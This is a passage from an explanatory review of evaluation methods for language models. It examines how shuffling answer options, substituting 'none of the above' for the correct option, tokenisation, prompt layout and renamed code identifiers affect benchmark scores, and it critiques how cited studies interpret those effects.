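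The audit found that two of those five orders were identical for 23% of the questions, so the seven trials sometimes included duplicates. The main experiments used three orders, and 16 of the 400 questions had repeated orders. Excluding orders already used would have prevented this. Three of the 400 questions also still had an "all of the above" or "none of the above" option. Shortening the list of options can change what such an option means, since "all of the above" becomes true if the only false option above it is removed. Ni kept the three questions and listed them in the released data.

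The audit also confirmed that the key of every shortened question still pointed to the original answer. This check is necessary but cannot show that the original answer was right. When Ni had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 827 of the keys, the model disputed 11.2% of them.

### Two shuffles of MMLU

Gupta and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all long since surpassed by newer models. They ran MMLU with the answer options in their original order and in two random shuffles, with five worked examples in the prompt. All ten models scored lower on the paper's own measure than on the original benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon-40B-Instruct from 54.7% to 39.8%. Scores fell further in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where Falcon went from 41.5% to 24.3% and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 38.9% to 22.2%.

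Gupta and colleagues also report that over 95% of MMLU was originally in logical order, and suggest that models may benefit from this as weaker students do. The figure is hard to interpret for the benchmark as a whole, because it is unclear what a logical order would be for four legal arguments. The explanation is plausible for mathematics, and if it is right, some of the fall in accuracy reflects harder questions rather than missing knowledge.

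The larger problem is the measure. It counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one, and averages the result over two shuffles. The researchers designed it to remove lucky guesses, and it removes most of them, but they compare it with ordinary accuracy, which still includes them. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that reordering lowered accuracy, because the both-correct score can be lower even when the model's accuracy is the same in every order.

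### How much of the fall is guessing?

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses among four options, independently each time. Its accuracy A and its both-correct score B are then

A = k + (1 − k)/4

B = k + (1 − k)/16

because a guess succeeds one time in four, and two guesses both succeed one time in sixteen. Eliminating *k* gives

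B = A − (1 − A)/4

So the score falls by a quarter of the model's error rate, even though the order doesn't affect the model's knowledge. The predictions in the table come from applying this formula to the accuracies that Gupta and colleagues published. Their paper does not report these predictions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Both correct, predicted (%) | Both correct, reported (%) | Unexplained fall (points) |
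|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 2.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 61.3 | 58.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 2.6 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 3.6 |
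| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 1.6 |

The average fall was 9.9 points, of which guessing predicts 8.1. It also predicts most of the extra fall in the problem-solving subjects, because the models knew less there. For Gemma, the formula predicts a fall from 38.9% to 23.6%, close to the reported 22.2%. Across the ten models, the unexplained part averages 2.4 points in those subjects, compared with 1.8 for the whole benchmark. This leaves room for only a small effect of disordered numbers.

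The formula does not show that the models were insensitive to order, because the both-correct score can't distinguish extreme position bias from random guessing. A model that chose A whenever it was unsure would be right in both orders only when the key was at A both times. If the keys are evenly spread, that happens one time in sixteen, which is about the same as a random guesser's score.

Real models also have partial knowledge. If a model narrowed each unknown question down to two options and then guessed, its score would fall by half its error rate instead of a quarter. Falcon's fall of 14.9 points is about a third of its error rate, so a mixture of blind and partly informed guesses would explain it. But a model that is unsure and still picks the same option every time would fall by less than the formula predicts.

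*Tampered ML* (2026) gives a reason not to dismiss every inconsistent answer as luck. It showed models pairs of machine-learning research designs, one original and one with a planted flaw, and asked them to pick the original. Each pair was presented in both orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation identified the relevant flaw 92.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. A model may find a good reason only after a lucky choice, but these figures suggest that order can also move a model away from an answer it knows enough to defend.

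Requiring success in more orders makes the score stricter. *Set-LLM* (2025) counts a question as wrong if any order of the options leads the model to a wrong answer. With 24 orders, guessing would almost never succeed in all of them, so the idealised model above would score very close to *k*. The score is therefore a reasonable estimate of secure knowledge, but the gap between it and ordinary accuracy is even less suitable as a measure of order sensitivity.

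### Does the order matter to students?

Students are a useful comparison, and reordering answer options seems to have little effect on their average scores. Brown and Singh (2021), in *Development and Validation of a conceptual survey instrument*, gave 226 physics students a thermodynamics test with five options per question. They randomly assigned each student one of four versions that differed only in the order of the options. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.994). Each student took only one version, so this result does not prove that individual students would have given the same answers in another order.

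These students would also do badly on a both-correct score. They averaged 36.9%, and if they knew some answers and guessed the rest among five options, they would answer only 24.3% of questions correctly in both of two orders. The real figure would probably be higher, because the wrong options reflect common misconceptions and students do not choose at random. Still, a group with no detectable order effect could easily fall several points on this measure.

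Ene and Webb found that option order affected the scores of students who spent less than 13.5 seconds per answer on average, but generally not those of slower students. They analysed the answers of 3,480 students to a test on electricity and magnetism. One online platform presented the options of nine questions in random order but kept "None of the above" last.

The fast students tended to choose options near the top of the list. On one hard question with nine options, 71% of the fast students in the lowest-scoring quarter chose one of the first four positions, compared with 52% of the slower ones. One student picked the first option throughout, finished in four minutes and scored 8, because the shuffle had moved several correct answers to the top. Others who did the same usually scored 5. The study was retrospective and its two platforms differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than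 a randomised trial. But the results are consistent with order mainly affecting guesses, and Ene and Webb recommend separating the fast responses before comparing scores.

### Newer models

Comparing ordinary accuracy across different orders avoids the guessing problem, since a random guess is equally likely to be right in any order. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Order Effect* with all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set. Without worked examples, GPT-4o's F1 score, which is similar to accuracy here, was 0.83 in both the original and a shuffled order. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.76 to 0.73 when the options were shuffled, but with five worked examples it rose from 0.74 to 0.75. GPT-4o's unchanged score suggests that it lost little on questions with options such as "all of the above", perhaps because it could tell what the question writer had meant.

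With four options, a random shuffle leaves the correct answer in the same position a quarter of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used a more demanding test on MMLU. They put every correct answer at A in one run, at B in the next, and so on. The table gives the difference between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, in percentage points.

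| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five worked examples | Chain of thought, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models were generally steadier, and a chain of thought helped nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 was barely affected when it ran as a reasoning model. The worked examples in the prompt can add to the measured bias, because their correct answers may favour certain letters. With a chain of thought, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V4's was 1.5 and 2.2. Gaps of a point or two may be chance, since the best of four scores will nearly always be a little above the worst.

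A model's accuracy can stay steady when options are reordered even if its answers to individual questions change. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that, if every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's letter choices equals the flip rate multiplied by how strongly the flipping answers favour certain letters. When the flips go equally in all directions, the second factor is zero, so the letter counts are balanced even if the flip rate is high.

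*Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and found that reordering the options changed the chosen answer on 63.5% of three-option questions. A question counted as a flip if the answer differed in any of the six possible orders, so this figure is not comparable with a flip rate from two orders. A lower flip rate also does not imply more knowledge. Hanna (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, describes a method in which the model answers without seeing the options and a program then picks the option closest in meaning. This method has a flip rate of zero by construction, but it was significantly less accurate.

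Even swapping two wrong options can change a model's answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, kept the correct answer at D and swapped the options at A and B. GPT-4's answers shifted significantly on two Chinese benchmarks where it was right about 63% of the time, but not on school science questions where it was right 93.5% of the time. A high score leaves few errors in which a bias could show. Similarly, *Bits or permutations?* cites a study by Tamba that could detect position bias only in models with accuracy between roughly 60% and 95%. Stability on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has no position bias.

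Models may also score higher when the options are in their original order. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro with the options as published, and that even small changes of position caused substantial drops. The paper attributes this to a reliance on position, but the same pattern could appear if the models had memorised the questions or if the options were easier to read in their original order.

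Before attributing a change in a model's score to the order of the options, testers should measure how much the score varies across repeated runs in the same order. *Medmarks* (2026) did this after Grok 4's score moved a lot between shuffles of a small medical benchmark. The score varied less when the order stayed the same, so reordering had an effect beyond the randomness of the model's output. A non-significant difference does not establish that the order is harmless. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) therefore planned an equivalence test on shuffled law-school admission questions, to check whether the data could rule out a difference larger than 2 percentage points in either direction.

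Passing all these tests would not show that a model had used the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions themselves, and put the correct option in each of the four positions. Each model's accuracy averaged over the positions differed by at most 2.2 points from its accuracy with a single order. If an option's wording reveals that it is correct, shuffling the options does not remove that clue.

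## What changes when the correct option is removed?

Shuffling the options leaves the correct one in the list, so a model may still find it by recognising familiar words. Some testers therefore replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", and the metamorphic relation requires the model to choose that instead. The testers assume that the other options, which were wrong in the original question, are still wrong, and that a model that knows the subject will reject them all. A program can make this change in any subject, and a model that has memorised the original answer will not find it in the list.

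### Two studies that blamed memorised patterns

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked every variant and confirmed that the new option was the correct answer in 68. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions with a chain of thought.

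| Model | Source items (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

These drops are net losses, but the paper's text confusingly calls them incorrect questions. Scimex's press summary, *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, accordingly reported that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong. DeepSeek actually got 11 wrong, six more than in the original version. Because the sample is small, DeepSeek-R1's drop is statistically significant by an exact test only if six answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right. With seven changes to wrong and one to right, p would be 0.07. The printed confidence intervals also seem to be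 for a set of 74 questions, because every limit is a multiple of 1/74. The larger drops are too big for these details to matter.

*None of the Others* made the same change without expert review. It relied on its automatic search for options such as "all of the above" to remove unsuitable questions. The 16 models had to reply with only a letter. They answered questions from MMLU and from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public. The table gives accuracy on the English versions for five of the models.

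| Model | MMLU, source items (%) | MMLU, variants (%) | UNED-Access, source items (%) | UNED-Access, variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Across all 16 models, accuracy fell by an average of 36 percentage points on MMLU and 32 on UNED-Access. The paper's headline losses of 57% and 50% are relative to the original score.

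Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. They interpret the drops in score as a sign that models rely on patterns instead. *None of the Others* also concludes that the models with the largest drops are probably answering from memory.

The paper's evidence about memorisation is weaker than it looks. The models lost nearly as much on the private questions as on the public ones, although they are unlikely to have seen the private ones in training. The abstract reports larger drops on questions in their original language, which would fit memorisation, but the paper's averages show slightly smaller drops there. On MMLU, which was written in English, the average loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, which was written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

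GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the MMLU variants. Random guessing would give about 25%, so ignorance of the subject can't explain the score. The model must have been avoiding the option, and the paper suggests it may have learned in training that the phrase is seldom correct.

### A wrong answer can become the best one

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the new key is doubtful. The question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the key is "a fetus". If that option is removed, "an embryo" is arguably the best answer, because it is the stage just before. Similarly, if a question offers cannulas of 18, 20, 22 and 24 gauge and the correct one is removed, the next size becomes the sensible choice.

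This problem affects any question whose key was only the best of the four options. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the most appropriate next step. Once the key is removed, one of the remaining diagnoses is still more likely than the others, and a solver who picks it has arguably followed the instructions. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against "none of the above" wherever the options are not absolutely true or false, because the solver then has to compare each option with every unlisted answer.

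Such questions seem to be common. Bedi and colleagues' clinician confirmed the new key for only 68 of 100 questions. Tam and colleagues accepted only questions with a single exact answer and options that do not form a progression, and had GPT-4o apply these rules to MMLU. On average, 73% of the questions in a science or mathematics subject qualified, compared with 57% in the humanities and 50% in the social sciences. The text search in *None of the Others* had kept 96% of the benchmark.

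If 30% of the new keys were doubtful and a careful solver picked the best remaining option in each of those questions, a model that is right 90% of the time would lose 27 points without any change in ability. This is more than the 24 points that o3-mini lost on MMLU, but far less than the 46 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost.

Tam and colleagues' filter is not very reliable either. They report that people and the model agreed on 72.4% of a 200-question sample, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the 72.4% is right, people disagreed with more than a quarter of the model's labels. They also instructed the model to accept a question that met any one of the criteria, so some questions with ordered options may have passed.

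### Rejecting every option

Even if the new answer key is certainly correct, the variant can be harder than the source item. A solver of the source item only has to find the right answer more convincing than the other three, while a solver of the variant has to be sure that all three remaining answers are wrong. If a student rejects each wrong answer 90% of the time, and the rejections are independent, the student will reject all three only 73% of the time.

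Some solvers can avoid this extra work. If they can work out the answer before reading the options, they only have to notice that it is missing, which is much easier in mathematics than in ethics. Tam and colleagues offer this explanation for their own results, in which models lost 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. (Their abstract gives different figures, but mathematics is again much less affected.)

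The results for o3-mini on the private exam show the same pattern within one model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 in mathematics on both versions. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature and from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology. A model that always avoided "None of the other answers" would have failed in mathematics too. The literature questions may also have had more doubtful answer keys, so comparing the subjects can't separate the effect of doubtful keys from that of the added difficulty.

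Familiarity can help people in the same way. *Manipulations of choice familiarity in multiple choice testing* notes that when the correct answer is the only familiar option, familiarity alone may be enough to identify it. Removing the correct answer also removes this cue.

Students seem to find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna in which the mean score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That 19.6-point drop falls between those of o3-mini and GPT-4o in the medical study. *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items* compared three versions of a test taken by 128 students. Including "none of the above" also made that test harder, but did not significantly change its reliability.

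However, the effect is not universal. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?* describes a classroom experiment in which students averaged 68% with and without a none-of-the-above option, although the result is compatible with a difference of 10 points either way. *A Systematic Assessment of ‘None of the Above’ on Multiple Choice Tests* (Pachai, DiBattista and Kim, 2015) describes guidelines for teachers as split on the option. A review by the psychologist Andrew Butler recommends never using it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' summary, *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018).

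*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a theoretical analysis, predicts that these items are harder than ordinary ones, but that guessing offsets some of the difficulty when "none of the above" is correct. A student who recognises none of the answers may choose it for that reason, which is a false pass. Models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo tend to avoid the option, so replacing the correct answer with it can overstate what students know and understate what models know.

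### A control with 28 models

Tam and colleagues had 28 models answer three versions of MMLU questions using a chain of thought. In one version, "None of the above" replaced the correct option, and in another it replaced a wrong option as a control.

| Model | Source items (%) | Wrong option replaced (%) | Key replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9 | 80.8 | 60.3 |
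| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 82.8 | 48.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 76.0 | 20.6 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8 | 67.4 | 35.0 |

Accuracy fell by about 6 points in the control and 39 when the phrase replaced the correct option, so the presence of the phrase alone explains little of the drop. Some of the 6 points may come from questions where the phrase was literally true because it was not the last option, as can happen in shuffled questions.

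The control does not show why models fail when the phrase is correct. In the control, the correct option is still in the list, so models don't have to reject every option. A model that never chooses the phrase even benefits, because it has only three options to choose from.

Accuracy also depends on the wording of the phrase. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 32.3% of the time when the correct option read "None of the above", but only 13.4% when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% and 37.6%, respectively. The wording doesn't change what a model needs to know about the subject, so the test also measures how the model responds to particular phrases.

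Training the model on such questions gives better evidence that missing knowledge is not the main cause. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong answers, written by a Llama model, to MMLU training questions, including versions with "None of the above". When the correct option was replaced, this model's accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for the same model trained only on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions, the two scored almost the same, at 63.6% and 63.2%. The training also raised accuracy with the correct option replaced from 18.2% to 38.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that were not in the training data.

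Part of this improvement came from the specially trained model choosing the phrase more readily. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, that model did worse, at 54.7% compared with 64.1%. But its average over the two changed versions was 10 points higher, so it had also become better at telling when the phrase was correct. Much of the original failure was evidently a habit that training could change without improving the model's knowledge of the subject.

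### What doubtful keys cannot explain

These objections do not explain all the results of the two original studies. In the medical study, a clinician had reviewed the questions, and scores fell by very different amounts across models. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected answer to 57 of the 68 variants, so a capable solver can reach at least those 57 keys. If the other 11 keys were all wrong, they would lower Llama-3.3-70B's score by about 13 points, but it fell by 38.

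Added difficulty is harder to rule out, because it affects some models more than others. A model's score on the source items does not predict how much it will be affected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 both answered 63 source items correctly, but on the variants Claude answered 23 fewer correctly and DeepSeek six fewer. *None of the Others* found a similar contrast between Claude and GPT-4o, whose scores were 2 points apart on the original MMLU questions and 18 points apart on the variants.

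Tam and colleagues also measured how well each question separates the strongest models from the weakest. In every subject area, replacing the correct option improved this separation. The altered questions therefore measure a real difference between models, probably in how well they detect that no option is right.

Rejecting a whole list of options is a useful skill in medicine, since a patient's illness may not be on the list that a doctor has in mind. For that reason alone, Bedi and colleagues' recommendation to keep current models in supporting roles, with human oversight, is reasonable. But the skill is an extra demand if the test is supposed to measure clinical reasoning, because a model can work out the right diagnosis in the source item and still be poor at rejecting a whole list.

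Testers could distinguish a lack of clinical knowledge from a failure to reject the listed options by having the model write its own answer before it sees them. If the removed answer was "reassurance" and the model writes that but then picks a treatment from the list, it had the clinical knowledge but failed to reject the options.

### Missing diagnoses and missing options in 2026

Newer models still seldom choose "None of the above" when the right answer is missing. *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 70 case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In 18 cases, the correct diagnosis was not listed. When the researchers added "None of the above" to every list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had answered 99.4% of ordinary rheumatology exam questions correctly, never chose it in those 18 cases. GPT-6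 Luna, which ran in a mode that returns probabilities instead of text, chose it in four. Laya, a small open-source model, chose it in nine, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was listed, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of case.

Models were asked for "the most likely diagnosis", which encourages them to name the best one on the list. The 18 cases were also unusually difficult. The lists consisted of diagnoses that AI systems had suggested in an earlier study, and in these 18 cases no system had suggested the right one. The 18 and the 52 are different cases rather than two versions of the same cases, so comparing their results does not measure a drop in performance.

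GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities suggest that it was less sure when the right diagnosis was missing. With the original lists, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90% in 23 of the 52 cases that had a correct option, but in only 1 of the 18 that did not. Those 18 cases may also have been harder, which would lower its confidence too. In either case, scoring only the chosen option hides this uncertainty.

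In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed all the options. They gave 12 models 2,576 questions from three medical benchmarks, once with options and once without. A separate language model judged whether each written answer matched the key, and an expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two specialised medical models lost the most.

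Part of this is because the models can no longer score by guessing, which would account for about 6 points if they had guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer. The new task is also harder, because the model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it. And without the list of options, a question such as "Which of these drugs can cause a cough?" may have several right answers, but the judge accepts only the one in the key.

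The study also tested memory more directly, by showing each model only the options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models did this for about a quarter of the questions, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it. For every model, the largest group of questions (56% to 71% of the total) was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

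Models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. Easier questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so this gap does not measure memory alone. But if memory mainly helped models recognise the right option, the gap should have narrowed when the options were withheld. Gaps tend to widen as scores move away from the ceiling, which may explain the increase, but there is no sign of narrowing. A large drop after the options are removed is therefore poor evidence that the original score came from memorised questions.

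## Is the model failing at the task or at the way it is written?

Removing the correct option changes the task, but other variants change only how the text is written, such as its spelling, its layout or the names in it. If a model's accuracy falls on one of these variants, the tester has to find out whether the model lacks the ability being tested or has trouble with the unfamiliar form.

### From text to tokens

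Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with an identification number. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds its list of tokens from a large collection of text. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe the steps:

1. Start with every single character as a token.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
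3. Merge the most common pair into a new token and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until the list reaches its planned size.

The tokeniser splits a new text by starting again from single characters and applying the same merges in the same order, so the result depends on the exact characters. Suppose a tiny tokeniser has learned five merges, in this order: e + n, i + l, c + il, p + en, and pen + cil. It turns "pencil" into one token, but changing a single character prevents this. The table also shows how the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

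| Text | Tokens | Token count |
|---|---|---|
| pencil | pencil | 1 |
| Pencil | P · en · cil | 3 |
| pensil | pen · s · il | 3 |
| pen cil | pen · (space) · cil | 3 |
| 8302080 | 830 · 208 · 0 | 3 |
| 8,302,080 | 8 · (comma) · 302 · (comma) · 080 | 5 |

A real tokeniser has learned far more merges and may have a whole token for a common capitalised word, but it often splits misspellings and rare words into pieces like this. The commas in the number change how its digits are grouped, and spaces in their place would do the same.

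Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. GPT-3 had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not for others, while Llama 2 gave every digit its own token. Adding commas to a number regroups its digits for GPT-4 but not for Llama 2, so the same variant can be a large change for one model and a small one for another.

### Why letters and digits are the most exposed

To count the letters in "pencil" or spell it, a person can look at the word, but a model that receives it as one token must have learned which letters the token stands for. Most questions about pencils do not make this extra demand, because they do not depend on how the word is spelled.

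Digit arithmetic has a different problem, which is that digits of equal value need to line up. With groups from the left, one of Singh and Strouse's additions becomes

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

The first two groups add up to 1,182, but the answer begins with the token 118, because it has one digit more and all its groups have shifted. With commas, the same addition is

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

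Now each group of the answer is the sum of the groups above it: 80 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11.

Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, after eight worked examples in the same format. Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Commas might have helped because they are familiar, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test the first explanation, the researchers used formats that are rare in ordinary text, such as 8#302#080, and accuracy stayed about as high as with commas. To test the second, they grouped the digits from the left with separators, which kept the number of tokens in the prompt the same, and this did not help.

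In a larger set of problems, 400 had an answer longer than either of the numbers added. Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of these. It nearly always got the first three digits right and got the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. When worked examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas first, it did nearly as well as when the commas were already there, so the low score did not mean that it could not add numbers of this length.

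These models are now outdated. The effect was already weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. It is still a reason to be cautious about older results, including the large-number effect in *GSM-Symbolic*, because making numbers longer also changes the tokens.

### The same text in unusual pieces

A typing error changes the text as well as the tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) separated the two by leaving the text unchanged and splitting it in ways the models' tokenisers would never produce, such as "cat" into "c" and "at". They tested random finer splits and splits into single characters on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the average share of its usual score that each model kept, and its accuracy on GSM8K word problems.

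| Model | Score kept, random splits (%) | Score kept, single characters (%) | GSM8K, usual split (%) | GSM8K, single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 | 87.3 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 | 73.9 | 38.1 |

The paper emphasises how much of their scores the models kept, which is surprising for input they had never seen in training, but the losses matter more to a tester. Llama lost 16 points on GSM8K although the text was unchanged. That is twice the drop that Gemma2-9b-it showed on new names and numbers, so a drop of this size in a small model may have nothing to do with reasoning or memorised answers. The share kept also overstates how well the models coped with multiple-choice questions, because guessing preserves part of the score. OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% on one set of easy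 science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

Splitting text into tokens in an unusual way can also improve accuracy. Grouping digits from the right raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%, which confirms Singh and Strouse's explanation without the use of commas. Splitting text into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%. Tests with the usual split had evidently understated Llama's ability, and not only in tasks about letters and digits.

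Models without instruction training did much worse and often replied in gibberish. When asked for a recipe, one began "I aam glade tio hear". The researchers think such a model treats the odd split as bad spelling and continues in the same style. If so, a garbled reply is poor evidence that the model failed to understand the question.

All the models in the study are small, and the better ones were less affected. Golsefid's results with real typing errors fit this pattern, since o4-mini lost almost no accuracy while Phi-4-mini lost 25 points.

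### Equivalent layouts

A prompt's layout can change a model's accuracy even when the wording is the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied details such as the colon after "Passage", the capitals in "Answer" and the line break between the two. They wrote rules that generate only formats a well-meaning user might choose, and tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, but for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. Larger models and more worked examples did not remove the gap.

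Such a spread can reverse a comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single format was fair to all of them. The spread depends on only the best and worst formats, so it grows as more formats are tried and does not measure the loss a typical user would suffer.

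Paraphrasing instructions has similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews two studies of this. In one, which covered 20 models and 39 tasks, paraphrasing changed the ranking of the models. In the other, Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with its best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Part of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that models often give a correct answer in a form that a rigid program fails to match. When language models judged the replies by meaning, prompt sensitivity looked much smaller, and the judges agreed closely with human annotators. The paper concludes that the sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. But text matching cannot fully explain the main figures from Sclar and colleagues, who counted an answer as correct if the model gave it the highest probability among the valid ones. This method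 can also go wrong if the model would have preferred a wording that is not on the list. When they did match text, the spreads were even larger, as *Flaw or Artifact?* would predict.

Some format failures leave no answer to score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examined a prompt that told models to put their answer in a box and showed the box with the placeholder "ANSWER" inside. Some models copied the placeholder and gave no answer. Scoring the first box in each reply instead of the last changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, since there was usually only one. The prompt needed fixing, and a method that only stopped the copying would have looked like an improvement in mathematics.

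### Names that point the wrong way

Renaming is a larger change of form, but a program can do it without changing the logic. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) uses Python's ability to reassign the names of built-in functions. Normally "len" gives the length of something and "print" displays it. After a line that swaps the two names, the code to display the length of x is len(print(x)) instead of print(len(x)).

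The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code, put such a swap in front of each, and compared the probabilities models gave to the correct continuation and the usual one. Every model preferred the usual, wrong code every time, and in some model families the preference grew with model size. Chat models asked to choose between the two programs did little better. Anthropic's two models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's less than 4%. The researchers concluded that models rely on shortcuts instead of understanding what code means.

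The models scored far below the 50% that guessing would give, which shows that they favored the familiar version. But this rename is hardly neutral, because it swaps the meanings of two very common words. The wrong continuation was also the function's original code, taken from popular public repositories that may well have been in the training data. The result shows that these models failed to apply the swap, but it is weaker evidence that they did not know what the functions do. There were also no human participants, so we can't compare the models' error rate with that of programmers.

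A fairer test separates meaningless names from misleading ones. *When Names Disappear* (2025) uses placeholders such as "var1" in one version and misleading names in another, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers up. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) made a similar pair of changes and compared small models with 50 computer science students at predicting the output of 20 short programs.

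| Solver | Original names (%) | Uninformative names (%) | Misleading names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
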